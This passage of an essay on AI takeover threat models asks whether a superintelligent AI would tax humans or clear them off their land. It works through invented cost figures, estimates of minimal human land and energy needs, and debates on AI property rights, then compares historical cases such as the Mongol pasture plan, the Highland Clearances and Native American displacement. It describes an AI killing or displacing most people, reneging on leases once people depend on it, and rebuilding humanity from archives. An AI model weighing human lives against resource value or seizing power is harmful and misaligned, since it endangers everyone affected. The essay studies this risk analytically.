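| 11–20 | 25 | Keep | Keep |
| 21–30 | 15 | Keep | Keep |
| 31–40 | 8 | Remove | Keep |
| 41–50 | 5 | Remove | Keep |
| 51–60 | 4 | Remove | Keep |
| 61–70 | 2 | Remove | Remove |
| 71–80 | 1 | Remove | Remove |
| 81–100 | 0 | Remove | Remove |

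Leaving aside the one-time clearing cost, an AI that had to treat everyone alike would clear all 100 people off their plots, because the plots would earn it 1,200 units and taxing the people only 1,000. An AI that could choose whom to keep would keep 30 people, collecting 800 units from them and earning 840 from the other 70 plots, for a total of 1,640.

The average can also make people look safer than they are. If machines earned only 9 units per plot, the AI would earn more by keeping everyone than by removing everyone, but it would still earn the most by removing the same 70 people. So most people could die even if people were worth more on average than the resources they use, which is the condition Thompson's argument relies on.

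Returns to machines also fall as the AI clears more plots, so it might not displace everyone. If the first ten plots earned 12 units each and each further ten earned 1.5 less per plot than the ten before, the AI would stop after displacing 50 people. The survivors' fear might also deter it, since they would have reason to wonder who was next and might stop investing. But if every cleared plot earned 12 units, fear would have to cut the tax from the 30 survivors by 80 percent before the AI did better by keeping everyone.

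Now suppose each person can live and work on a quarter of a plot. Machines would earn only 3 units from what each person uses, so the AI keeps 60 people instead of 30. Even an AI that had to treat everyone alike would now keep them all. It would get 1,900 units, with 1,000 from tax and 900 from the 75 plots people gave up, compared with 1,200 if it removed everyone.

The result reverses only if people can pay as much tax from less land. A farmer with a quarter of the land would harvest less, but an electrician's work doesn't require farmland. Settlements, where people produce nearly everything but food, cover only about 125 square meters per person, compared with 6,000 square meters of farmland.

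### Leasing the land to machines

People could give up the use of most of their land and still own it. Suppose a household keeps a twelfth of its plot to live on and leases the rest to machines for 11 units per period. The AI takes all 11 as a tax on rent. If it also collects 3 in tax from the household's work, it gets 14, which is more than the 12 it would earn by clearing the household off the plot.

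In the earlier estimates, a hectare of solar farm was worth up to $114,000 a year to an AI whose next best choice was to put its data centers in orbit. At that price, an average person's 0.6 hectares of farmland could rent for about $68,000 a year, nearly five times what the average person now produces. Rents would fall as more people leased their land, and would fall to zero if launches became cheap enough.

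A ruler can also tax rent more heavily than grain. Farmers plant less if they lose half their harvest to tax, but taxing rent does not reduce the amount of land. The AI could therefore tax rent at close to 100 percent without losing revenue.

But the AI could collect the same 11 units by taking the land. If the household's work brought in only half a unit, the AI would get 11.5 by leaving it there and 12 by clearing it away. The rent makes no difference to that choice, but the amount the AI gives up to keep the household falls from 12 units to 1, the value of its subsistence footprint. If people paid less than that, the AI would still need some other reason to respect their title.

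An AI might lease people's land rather than seize it because people who expect to be paid will leave quietly. Suppose removing a household by force costs 40 units and moving it with its consent costs 10. If the household pays no tax on its work, leasing saves the AI 30 units once and costs it 1 unit in every later period. The AI prefers the lease if its discount factor is below about 0.97, and force if it is more patient than that.

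Even the impatient AI might not keep the bargain. Once people lived in a compact habitat that the AI supplied with power and air, it could remove them using almost no resources. People who foresaw this would resist moving, and the AI would lose the saving that had made the lease attractive.

### Would anyone respect the title?

*Give AIs a stake in the future*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that once AIs outcompete people at work, humanity's whole stake in the future will depend on laws, contracts and property rights surviving. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi, who works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs, expects them to survive if AIs own property too. He argues that even if human labor were worth nothing and people lived entirely off land and shares, AIs would leave them alone, because an AI that saw others rob people would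 worry about its own property.

Assadi cites Russia as a warning in the AXRP podcast episode *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). He says industrial output fell by 80 percent after the Bolsheviks confiscated land and factories in 1918. A civil war was going on at the same time, so confiscation cannot account for the whole fall.

The host, Daniel Filan, objected that AIs could rob only the owners who produce nothing, so an AI that still had a job would have no reason to feel threatened. Assadi replied that today's useful AIs will also become obsolete and will want to keep what they have saved. If stronger AIs robbed people for being useless, weaker AIs might therefore strike or demand higher pay. Filan pointed out that the stronger AIs could seize the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves, which would make robbing them more profitable than most human conquests have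 been. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might destroy the computers first.

This is a good reason for many AIs of different abilities to respect human property. It doesn't apply to Thompson's monopolist, a single AI that can do everything itself and so doesn't need to worry about frightening others. Assadi recognizes this. He told AXRP that the risk of human extinction or enslavement would be perhaps 5 to 10 percent even if AIs had property rights, largely because one AI might pull far ahead of everyone else.

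People might also keep some of their property but lose the rest. In a private letter to William Henry Harrison in 1803, President Thomas Jefferson wrote that Native Americans who took up farming on "a small piece of land" would see that their forests were useless to them. He hoped influential individuals would run up debts at government trading posts and give up land to pay them. If a tribe fought, he wrote, the United States would seize all its land. Assadi thinks the tribes might have needed about a tenth of their land under this policy, and calls the policy economically rational, though not necessarily just. An AI might likewise leave people with title to far less than they started with.

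In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that owners of capital would keep their position even if nobody broke the law. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, but within one or two centuries they had lost their dominance, in many countries peacefully. Most of the growth went to new firms in new industries, which outsiders found hard to invest in. Landowners also knew what a field would yield but not what a factory on it would earn, so they could not charge the factory owner all that the land was worth to him. People leasing land to a superintelligence would be at a much greater disadvantage.

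If existing owners capture 99 percent of the value in each round of growth and newcomers get the rest, the original owners hold 37 percent after 100 rounds. Millidge thinks existing owners probably capture less than half in each round. If they captured half, the original owners' share would drop below 1 percent after seven rounds.

He acknowledges that the owners' income need not shrink with their share. If the economy doubles each time their share halves, their income stays the same, and he thinks people could live much better than they do now. They would be in danger if the price of food and energy rose faster than their income. Owning land would protect them as long as land stayed scarce, but most people own very little. One commenter on his post guessed that somewhat more than 1 percent of Americans could easily live off land rents.

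### How little a person needs

Dense living can save a great deal of land without saving energy. In *On 10^12*, Marchetti (1978) worked out how a trillion people might live comfortably on Earth in enormous covered cities, two-thirds of them floating on the sea. There would be 500 square meters of the planet's surface per person, but buildings would cover only a tenth of it and the rest would stay wild. Each person would have 100 tons of building materials and other goods, and 10 kilowatts of power, more than four times today's average.

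A trillion people would release 10,000 terawatts of heat, ten times Freitas's climate limit. Marchetti proposed offsetting this heat by reflecting an extra tenth of the sunlight. If only a tenth of the globe were built up, the roofs would have to reflect nearly all the light that hit them. Eight billion people would release 80 terawatts, less than a tenth of that limit, so they would not need the extra reflection. Their buildings would cover 400,000 square kilometers, slightly more than Japan.

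Growing food takes up most of the land people use now, but it doesn't have to. Goff (2025), in *Theoretical Limits to Growth*, reports a 1967 estimate by de Wit that Earth's land could feed about a trillion people, or one per roughly 130 square meters, if crops grew as fast as photosynthesis allows. If everyone also had 750 square meters for homes and other uses, the limit would fall to 146 billion. *Space Farm Electrical Requirements* describes a design for a 100-person space settlement whose varied farm would use about 160 square meters per person (61 people per hectare), close to de Wit's figure.

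Bright artificial light reduces the area further. *Agriculture for Space* (Wheeler, 2017) describes early algae systems that needed 5 to 50 square meters and 10 to 100 kilowatts of lighting to make oxygen for one person. It also summarizes later NASA experiments with crops, which suggest that 20 to 25 square meters would supply a person's oxygen and about 50 would supply their food.

Trials with people inside give similar results. Researchers in Beijing sealed three volunteers into a habitat called Lunar Palace for 105 days. According to *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space*, 69 square meters of plants could not absorb all the carbon dioxide from three men, but could absorb it from one man and two women. In a later trial, two crews of four took turns living there for 370 days. *Microbiomes of air dust collected during the ground-based closed bioregenerative life support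 experiment "Lunar Palace 365"* gives the area of the whole installation as 160 square meters, or 40 per occupant.

*Food in space from hydrogen oxidizing bacteria* estimates that plants grown under lamps turn about 3 percent of the electricity into food energy. Bacteria that feed on hydrogen can convert about 20 percent, and they grow in a tank, producing something that looks and tastes like wheat flour. Supplying the 100 watts a body uses would take about 3,300 watts of electricity with plants and 500 with bacteria. Marchetti also planned to feed his cities with microbes, and allowed 500 watts per person.

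The last column below assumes solar farms that deliver 10 watts per square meter. The figures for uploads use the earlier estimates that a brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations per second and that AI data centers perform about 10¹² per watt.

| Arrangement | Power per person | Solar farm per person |
|---|---|---|
| Marchetti's city, everything included | 10,000 W | 1,000 m² |
| Food from plants under lamps | 3,300 W | 330 m² |
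| Food from bacteria | 500 W | 50 m² |
| Upload on today's chips, lowest estimate | 1,000 W | 100 m² |
| Upload on today's chips, highest estimate | 1,000,000 W | 100,000 m² |
| Upload on chips as efficient as a brain | 20 W | 2 m² |

A frugal habitat might use 500 watts per person for food and 1,000 for air, water and heating. Each person would need about 200 square meters, with 50 to live in and 150 for a solar farm. That is a thirtieth of what people use now. At $114,000 per hectare per year, the land would be worth about $2,300 a year to the AI.

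Greenblatt ranked uploading as the option that takes the fewest resources, but on today's chips an upload could use far more power than a living person. Copying a particular brain might also take more computing than matching the work it does. Better chips would reduce the power needed. Marchetti estimated that a kilowatt could eventually process about 10²⁰ bits per second. If each operation handles 100 bits, a kilowatt would then be enough for even the highest estimate in the table. The AI could also save power by running uploaded people more slowly, at a tenth of the speed for a tenth of the power.

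### What they could pay, and who would count as alive

Someone who lives on 1,500 watts and works 2,000 hours a year uses about 6.6 kilowatt-hours for each hour of work. Five H100 chips use about the same amount in an hour. So on energy alone, the AI gains by keeping a worker only if a machine would need more than five of those chips to do the job. If the habitat also housed children and retired people, so that residents worked 900 hours a year on average, the threshold would be about eleven chips.

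Estimates of the computing needed to match a brain range from one chip to a thousand, so if software were as good as a brain and chips stayed as they are, many people could still be worth keeping. But if chips doubled in efficiency every two years, after a decade a worker would be worth keeping only if they saved the AI as much computing as 160 of today's chips provide. People would probably stay useful longest for physical work, which they would have to leave the habitat to do.

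An upload competes with AI even more directly, because it runs on the same chips. The AI would run an upload only if the upload earned more per chip than the AI's own software. The AI could also copy uploads, so a hundred thousand copies of one good engineer could replace everyone else who did the same work. Even if uploads were very productive, the AI might have no reason to run more than a few different people.

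Most people would presumably count life in one of Marchetti's cities as human survival, but they agree much less about digital minds. Filan told Assadi that he would consider a digital emulation of a human to be human. In the discussion under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, the post's author goes further, suggesting that a stingy superintelligence could skip uploading and rebuild humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. That would kill everyone now living but, in the author's view, preserve the future of humanity. A reader who had decided against having their brain frozen for later revival said that a copy with similar memories would be more like a twin.

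## What rulers and landlords did when land was worth more without its people

So far, the values of *T* (what a ruler collects from people) and *R* (what their resources would earn without them) have mostly been invented. Some rulers and landlords had to make the same choice with real money, and a few left records of the amounts.

### Taxes or pasture in northern China

By 1230 the Mongols had been fighting in northern China for almost twenty years. *Yelü Chucai's Movement in the Mongolian Court Described in Yuanshi* (Sletneva, 2022) describes a dispute at the court of Ögedei Khan, Genghis Khan's son and successor, over what to do with the people they had conquered. Some generals and courtiers wanted to destroy the population and turn its fields into pasture. Yelü Chucai, an adviser who had studied Chinese government, wanted to tax the people instead. Ögedei let him try after he promised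 yearly revenue of 500,000 liang of silver (about 19 metric tons), 80,000 pieces of silk and over 400,000 shi of grain (about 29,000 tons).

Yelü was offering the khan the steady income of Olson's stationary bandit. Until then Mongol commanders had kept what they took from the Chinese, and Ögedei's court had received no taxes from the region. The generals would lose their plunder under regular taxation, and they feared that Mongols who mixed with farmers and townspeople would lose the qualities that had brought them to power. So the court was deciding who would get the income as well as which use of the land would earn more. A single AI that owned everything would only have to decide which use earned more.

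Yelü set up tax offices in ten regions and staffed them with officials of the defeated Jin dynasty. A decree of 1231 made these offices independent of the local authorities. According to the *Yuanshi*, the official history of the Mongol dynasty in China, silver revenue had reached 1.1 million liang by 1238, after the Mongols had conquered more territory. A merchant then won the right to collect the taxes by promising 2.2 million. In one region, the state salt monopoly brought in 347,000 liang a year in the early 1240s and 900,000 a year from 1243.

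Sletneva takes the salt figures as evidence that Yelü's policy worked. They do show that a living population could pay far more than he had promised, but he probably deserves little credit for the increase in 1243, because he lost his influence after Ögedei died in 1241 and died himself in June 1243.

The sources are favorable to Yelü. One of the main ones is his tomb inscription, written by a contemporary, and Sletneva warns that Chinese works embellish the deeds of Genghis Khan's associates. Yelü's admirers had a reason to exaggerate the generals' plan, since he looks better if his taxes saved millions of lives. The salt figures are more trustworthy because they come from the economic chapters of the *Yuanshi*, not from his biography.

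Nobody seems to have recorded what the pasture would have earned. The land tax of 1236 was only about 31 kilograms of grain per hectare on medium-quality fields, so farming and grazing may have been closer in value than Yelü's totals suggest, although people also paid in silver, silk and salt. The Mongols kept seizing some farmland for grazing even after Ögedei chose taxation.

### What sheep farmers could pay

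Much better figures survive from the Highland Clearances, when landlords in northern Scotland evicted tenants from whole districts, mostly between 1760 and 1860. British mill owners wanted wool, and landlords found that sheep could graze the hills profitably all year. Sheep farmers, many of them from southern Scotland and northern England, offered rents that small tenants could not match.

| Land | Earlier rent | Later rent | Increase |
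|---|---|---|---|
| Glengarry estate | £732 (1768) | £4,184 (1802) | 5.7 times |
| Sheep farm at Lairg, Sutherland | Just over £400 | £1,200 (1807) | Almost 3 times |
| Six large farms in Assynt, Sutherland | £980 | £2,679 | 2.7 times |
| Part of the Strathy estate | £185 from 18 families | £400 from one farmer | 2.2 times |

*The Highland Clearances* (Cameron, 2015) gives the Glengarry figures, and *Papers on Sutherland Estate Management* (Adam, 1972), an edition of the estate's records, gives those for Lairg and Assynt. Sheep cannot account for the whole increase at Glengarry, because prices in general rose over those 34 years. The Lairg and Strathy figures are better evidence, because they compare the same land just before and after a change of tenants. In Assynt, the new sheep and cattle farms went to people who were already tenants there, and the rent was £1,898 for the first five years,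 then £2,679.

In one case the tenants had a chance to outbid the sheep farmer. In December 1813 the Sutherland estate took bids for Rhiloisk, a large stretch of the valley of Strathnaver. The people living there and a shepherd from the next county both made offers, but lost to Patrick Sellar, a lawyer who helped manage the estate. Because of the competition, Sellar paid £60 more than he had expected.

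Land could bring in more rent without its people and still produce less. A landlord compares the rents that tenants can pay, which exclude the food they grow and eat. The 18 families at Strathy paid about £10 each. If each also grew food worth £15 for itself, a figure invented for this example, their land produced at least £455 a year, more than the sheep farmer's rent. The landlord would still have gained £215 a year by evicting them. Sellar complained that tenants in Sutherland used up too much of what they produced in keeping idle families.

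The tenants' fields covered only a small part of the hills, but sheep farmers could not work around them. Devine (1987) explains that flocks needed low ground to survive the winter, and people lived and grew their crops there. The Lairg farm was short of winter grazing, and its tenants sometimes paid their rent late. So people who use only a small share of the land may still be in the way if that share makes the rest productive.

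Sheep farming also needed very little labor. The usual rule was one shepherd to 600 sheep, so about 220 shepherds could have managed the 130,000 sheep that Devine reports in Sutherland by 1820.

### Paying in soldiers

Small tenants had once provided their landlords with soldiers as well as money. In 1799 the Countess of Sutherland tried to raise a regiment, but few men came forward. Her legal agent, Colin Mackenzie, toured the farms of Assynt and asked about each one, "What rent would this farm fetch if in the hands of one Tenant?" In a letter that Adam prints, he told the countess he wanted people to think he was preparing to rearrange the farms. Men who had refused to enlist soon changed their minds.

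Mackenzie thought that tenants still held their land by "a Sort of Military tenure", under which a family that supplied a soldier had a better claim to stay. The countess wrote more bluntly that if the men would not enlist, they need no longer be considered "any advantage over sheep or any useful animal". Adam reads this as wounded pride, and no general eviction followed. Still, her remark compares *T* and *R* unusually clearly, and she had the power to act on it.

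The estate promised land to some recruits, which caused so many disputes that it never recruited that way again. By the time large sheep farms arrived in 1807, its tenants had lost much of their value as a source of soldiers and had to compete with the sheep farms mainly on the rent they could pay.

### Why landlords first kept people on the coast

Landlords in the early Clearances usually moved people within the region instead of driving them out. Devine estimates that the Sutherland estate settled 8,000 to 9,000 people on the coast between about 1810 and 1825. Cameron puts the number removed in Sutherland between 1807 and 1821 at nearly 10,000. The county's population nevertheless grew from 20,774 in 1755 to 25,518 in 1831.

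People on the coast could be useful on very little land. Along the western shores and in the islands they gathered and burned seaweed to make kelp, a source of alkali for soap and glass. By 1815 kelp-making employed 25,000 to 30,000 people. Cameron notes that the new holdings were too small to live on, so tenants had to make kelp to pay the rent, and the landlords took huge profits from it. In Sutherland the managers planned for people to fish. Richards writes in *The Mind of Patrick Sellar (1780-1851)* that Sellar thought people "must worship industry or starve" and should depend entirely on fishing.

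Landlords who did this collected rent from sheep farmers inland and profited from the people they had moved to the shore. A ruler who keeps people on a quarter of a plot gains in the same way, from both the people and the land they give up. Profiting from both also gave landlords a reason to stop people from leaving. In 1803 they persuaded Parliament to pass a law that made the voyage to North America more expensive, and presented it as a way to protect passengers from bad conditions on board.

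### When the work lost its value

The price of kelp fell from around £10 a ton in 1810 to £3 13s. in 1828, as foreign competition returned after the Napoleonic Wars and the chemical industry found other sources of alkali. Fishing stagnated and cattle prices dropped, but the population kept growing. Landlords now had crowded coastal settlements that produced little for them.

Landlords also had to feed people in bad years. On Clanranald's estate in Uist, the landlord spent £3,353 on meal for the people in 1812 and over £6,000 between 1815 and 1818, according to Electric Scotland, a website about Scottish history. Letting land to a sheep farmer often ended the cost of managing small tenants as well, according to the same site. In Sutherland, a failed harvest in 1807 forced the estate to import grain while tenants fell behind with their rent. In the famine of 1816 and 1817, Sellar estimated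 that 12,000 to 15,000 people on the estate would lack food for three or four months.

A landlord's *T* was therefore the rent minus famine relief and the cost of collection, and in a bad year it could be negative. Sellar saw relief and low rents as a subsidy and argued that paying for people to emigrate would be better. His employers were slower to accept this, but many landlords eventually agreed. A reform of the poor law in 1845 added to their fears, because they might have to pay for relief for people who were fit to work.

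The potato crop failed in 1846, and over the next ten years landlords paid for about 10,000 people to sail to British North America. Many tenants could choose only between eviction with a paid passage and eviction without one. In under fifty years, landlords as a class had gone from obstructing emigration to paying for it. Their legal power over tenants stayed much the same throughout, so the change fits the idea that they kept tenants while the tenants' work was profitable. But hunger and overcrowding grew over the same period, and some landlords sincerely believed that people would be better off abroad, so the change could have other causes.

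The higher value of the land did not last either. Wool prices had fallen so far by 1822 that Sellar asked for a lower rent. Highland sheep farming went into a crisis in the 1880s and, according to *Highland sheep farming, 1850-1900* (Edinburgh University Press, 2015), never recovered. Its limited revival in the twentieth century relied on public subsidies and on rearing lambs to be fattened farther south. A ruler who expects *R* to fluctuate like this has some reason to wait before removing people, because it may be hard to get them back.

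### A rich family and a small gain

Debt does not explain the largest clearances in Sutherland. The family had borrowed about £19,000 against parts of the estate before 1802, and Mackenzie seems to have felt the need for more revenue when sheep farmers first made offers. But in 1803 the countess's husband, who became Marquis of Stafford that year, inherited the income from a canal fortune, an average of £64,544 a year up to 1816. The whole Sutherland estate had brought in about £7,700 a year. Other Highland landlords were under more financial pressure, because living like an aristocrat was getting more expensive and they had few other ways to pay for it.

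The Lairg sheep farm raised the rent by a little under £800 a year, about 1 percent of what the marquis received from the canals. The family could have left the people of Lairg alone and hardly noticed the lost rent. The family also had some concern for them. Mackenzie wanted to keep most of the population in the county, and in 1808, after problems rehousing the people of Lairg, the family considered delaying further removals until it had tried out new settlements.

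By 1816 the estate had spent over £30,900 on a coal mine, salt pans, a harbor and houses at Brora. It hoped to make money there, but its chief agent, James Loch, came to defend the mine mainly for the work and activity it would bring to the estate. The extra rent from the large farms at Lairg and in Assynt, about £2,500 a year, would have taken more than twelve years to cover this spending.

This fits neither the displacement view nor the cheap-preservation view well. A family interested only in revenue would hardly have spent so much on giving people somewhere else to live and work. But a family that cared slightly about the people, and could easily afford to act on that concern, still moved them. Its managers believed that fishing villages would make people more industrious and protect them from famine. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly expect that an AI that cared a little about humans might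 prefer to improve them.

### What law and opinion prevented

The law made it easy to clear land. Most small tenants had no lease and held their land from year to year, so a landlord needed only an order from the local court to evict them. Resistance was more of a problem. The removal of tenants from the valley of Kildonan in 1813 led to riots, and the authorities sent in soldiers.

In 1814 Sellar supervised evictions in Strathnaver on land he was about to farm himself. Donald Macleod, a stonemason who said he had been there, wrote many years later that Sellar let his men burn a house with a bedridden old woman inside. Neighbors carried her out, and she died within five days. The National Library of Scotland's *1814-20*, which reprints Macleod's account, cautions that anger affected his memory but says there is supporting evidence for events of this kind. In 1816 a jury acquitted Sellar of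 charges that included culpable homicide, the Scottish term for manslaughter. Richards doubts that anyone will ever settle whether Sellar was guilty.

The family removed Sellar from the management within about a year because of public criticism. Loch told the countess privately that Sellar had been guilty of "many very oppressive and cruel acts". But Sellar kept his farm, and the estate carried out further clearances in 1819. Cameron suggests that a conviction might have changed policy on this estate and others.

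Public opinion mattered more later. In the 1840s the second Duke of Sutherland considered breaking up the big sheep farms, partly to satisfy the public. When Sellar pointed out that he paid £2,200 a year in rent, always on time, the duke replied that money was not the only consideration. An act of 1886 gave small tenants in the Highlands secure possession of their land, about thirty years after the worst of the evictions had ended.

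### Dense and sparse colonies

*Reversal of Fortune* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2002) examines a similar choice in the European colonies. It argues that in rich, densely populated places such as Mexico and India, colonizers could profit by taking over existing systems of tax and tribute, or by forcing people to work in mines and on plantations. In sparsely populated places there were few people to exploit, so Europeans settled in large numbers and set up laws that protected their own property.

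As evidence, they compared how prosperous former colonies were in 1500 with their incomes today. They measured prosperity in 1500 by population density and the share of people living in towns. Colonies that were more prosperous then tend to be poorer now. A place where the share living in towns was 10 percentage points lower in 1500 had about twice the income per person in 1995. The economists concluded that settlers' institutions encouraged investment in a way that institutions built for extraction did not.

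Critics question whether institutions caused this reversal. Glaeser, La Porta and colleagues (2004), in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?*, pointed out that settlers also brought their education and skills. Chanda, Cook and Putterman (2014), in *Persistence of Fortune*, found that the reversal disappears after accounting for the ancestry of each country's present population. Descendants of people who were prosperous in 1500 still tend to be prosperous, but many now live elsewhere.

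That criticism does less damage to the part of the argument used here. If anything, it emphasizes that newcomers largely replaced the earlier inhabitants in places like Australia and the United States, but not in India. Density in 1500 is a rough guide to *T* per hectare, because a crowded province has more people to tax. But it is also a guide to the clearing cost, because a crowded province is harder to empty and leaves less room for settlers. The data therefore cannot show whether a colonizer kept people for their taxes or could not have removed them.

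Disease killed a large part of the native population of the Americas, often before many settlers arrived, and so emptied land that nobody had yet decided to clear. In much of tropical Africa and Asia, disease instead killed Europeans and discouraged others from settling.

### Buying land or fighting for it

Yudkowsky's example of Native Americans, whose labor was not necessarily worth more than their land, concerns one of these sparsely populated places. White Americans at first acquired much of this land by treaty and later took more of it by force. *Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) argues that settlers chose whichever method cost them less.

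Suppose settlers want a valley and are sure they could win it in a war that would cost them 30. Negotiating and enforcing a treaty would cost 8, so they gain by making one as long as they pay the tribe less than 22. Now suppose the government has a standing army and taxpayers cover 25 of the 30. War costs the settlers only 5, which is less than the treaty would cost them even if the tribe gave the land away. So they fight, although the country as a whole pays more than it would have for a treaty. (The numbers are invented.)

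Anderson and McChesney found that the timing of the battles fits this explanation. Early settlers who fought in local militias bore much of the risk and expense themselves. After the Mexican War and the Civil War, the United States had a larger professional army, whose officers had careers to advance, and battles became much more common. Negotiation also became harder as settlers reached the Great Plains, where one leader could seldom bind all the groups who used the land to an agreement. Congress ended treaty-making with tribes in 1871.

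The price in a treaty depended on how much trouble the tribe could cause, not on what the land was worth to either side. Most tribes lost their land whether settlers bought it or fought for it, but those able to resist got better terms or more time. An AI that nobody could resist would not have this reason to pay, though it might still pay a little if people who left willingly did less damage.

Taxing the tribes was hardly an option. Fur traders had depended on Native hunters and had good reason to keep them hunting. Farmers wanted the land itself and could work it with their own families or with enslaved people. As farmers replaced fur traders, Native labor became less valuable to the newcomers, while the land became more valuable without that labor.

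### The cases on the same terms

| | Taxable output | Repurposing value | Clearing cost | Law and opinion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern China, about 1230 | High once the khan collected it | Pasture, value unknown | Probably low for an army already there | Hardly any limit on the khan | Taxation, with some land seized |
| Highlands before 1815 | Low rents, plus soldiers and kelp | 2 or 3 times the old rent, sometimes more | Low in law, higher with new settlements | Weak | People moved to the coast |
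| Highlands, 1820s to 1850s | Low rents minus famine relief | Sheep rents, less secure than before | Often a passage overseas | Growing | Eviction and emigration |
| Densely populated colonies | High, from tribute and forced labor | Low without new settlers | High | Weak | Exploitation |
| North America | Low after the fur trade | High as farmland | A treaty or a war | Treaties, often broken | Displacement |

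In general, people stayed where they could pay a lot and lost their land where they could not, as a revenue motive predicts. But only the Highland records give rents for the same land with and without its people. In the other rows, "high" and "low" are judgments made with knowledge of what happened, so the pattern may look neater than it was.

The desire for revenue also doesn't explain several of the decisions. The Mongol generals wanted to preserve a way of life, the Sutherland family spent heavily on a plan to improve its tenants, and many American settlers hated or feared their neighbors. Some of these motives harmed the people on the land and others helped them, so we can't predict what effect removing them all would have.

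All of these rulers and landlords still needed people. The Mongols would have needed herders, the landlords needed shepherds and people to buy wool, and colonization needed settlers. Displacement meant replacing one population with another that earned more from the land. Feeding and paying the newcomers reduced *R*, and a ruler who couldn't find enough willing settlers had to make do with the people already there. An AI whose machines could build and run themselves would not face these limits, so these cases probably understate how often *R* would exceed *T* for a superintelligence.

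Most of the displaced also had somewhere to go, even if it was worse. Tenants from Strathnaver went to the coast, later tenants went to Canada or Australia, and tribes moved west or onto reservations. A landlord could therefore evict a family without deciding to kill it. If there had been nowhere to send people, clearing the land would have cost more, and some landlords who were willing to evict their tenants might have refused to let them die. An AI that wanted the whole planet would leave people with nowhere to go unless it built them a refuge.

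Of these cases, only the plan to turn northern China into pasture openly involved killing nearly everyone who lived there. Ögedei rejected it after he was promised silver, silk and grain. His armies had massacred whole towns, so he probably had few scruples about the killing itself, and we don't know what he would have done if the pasture had been worth more.
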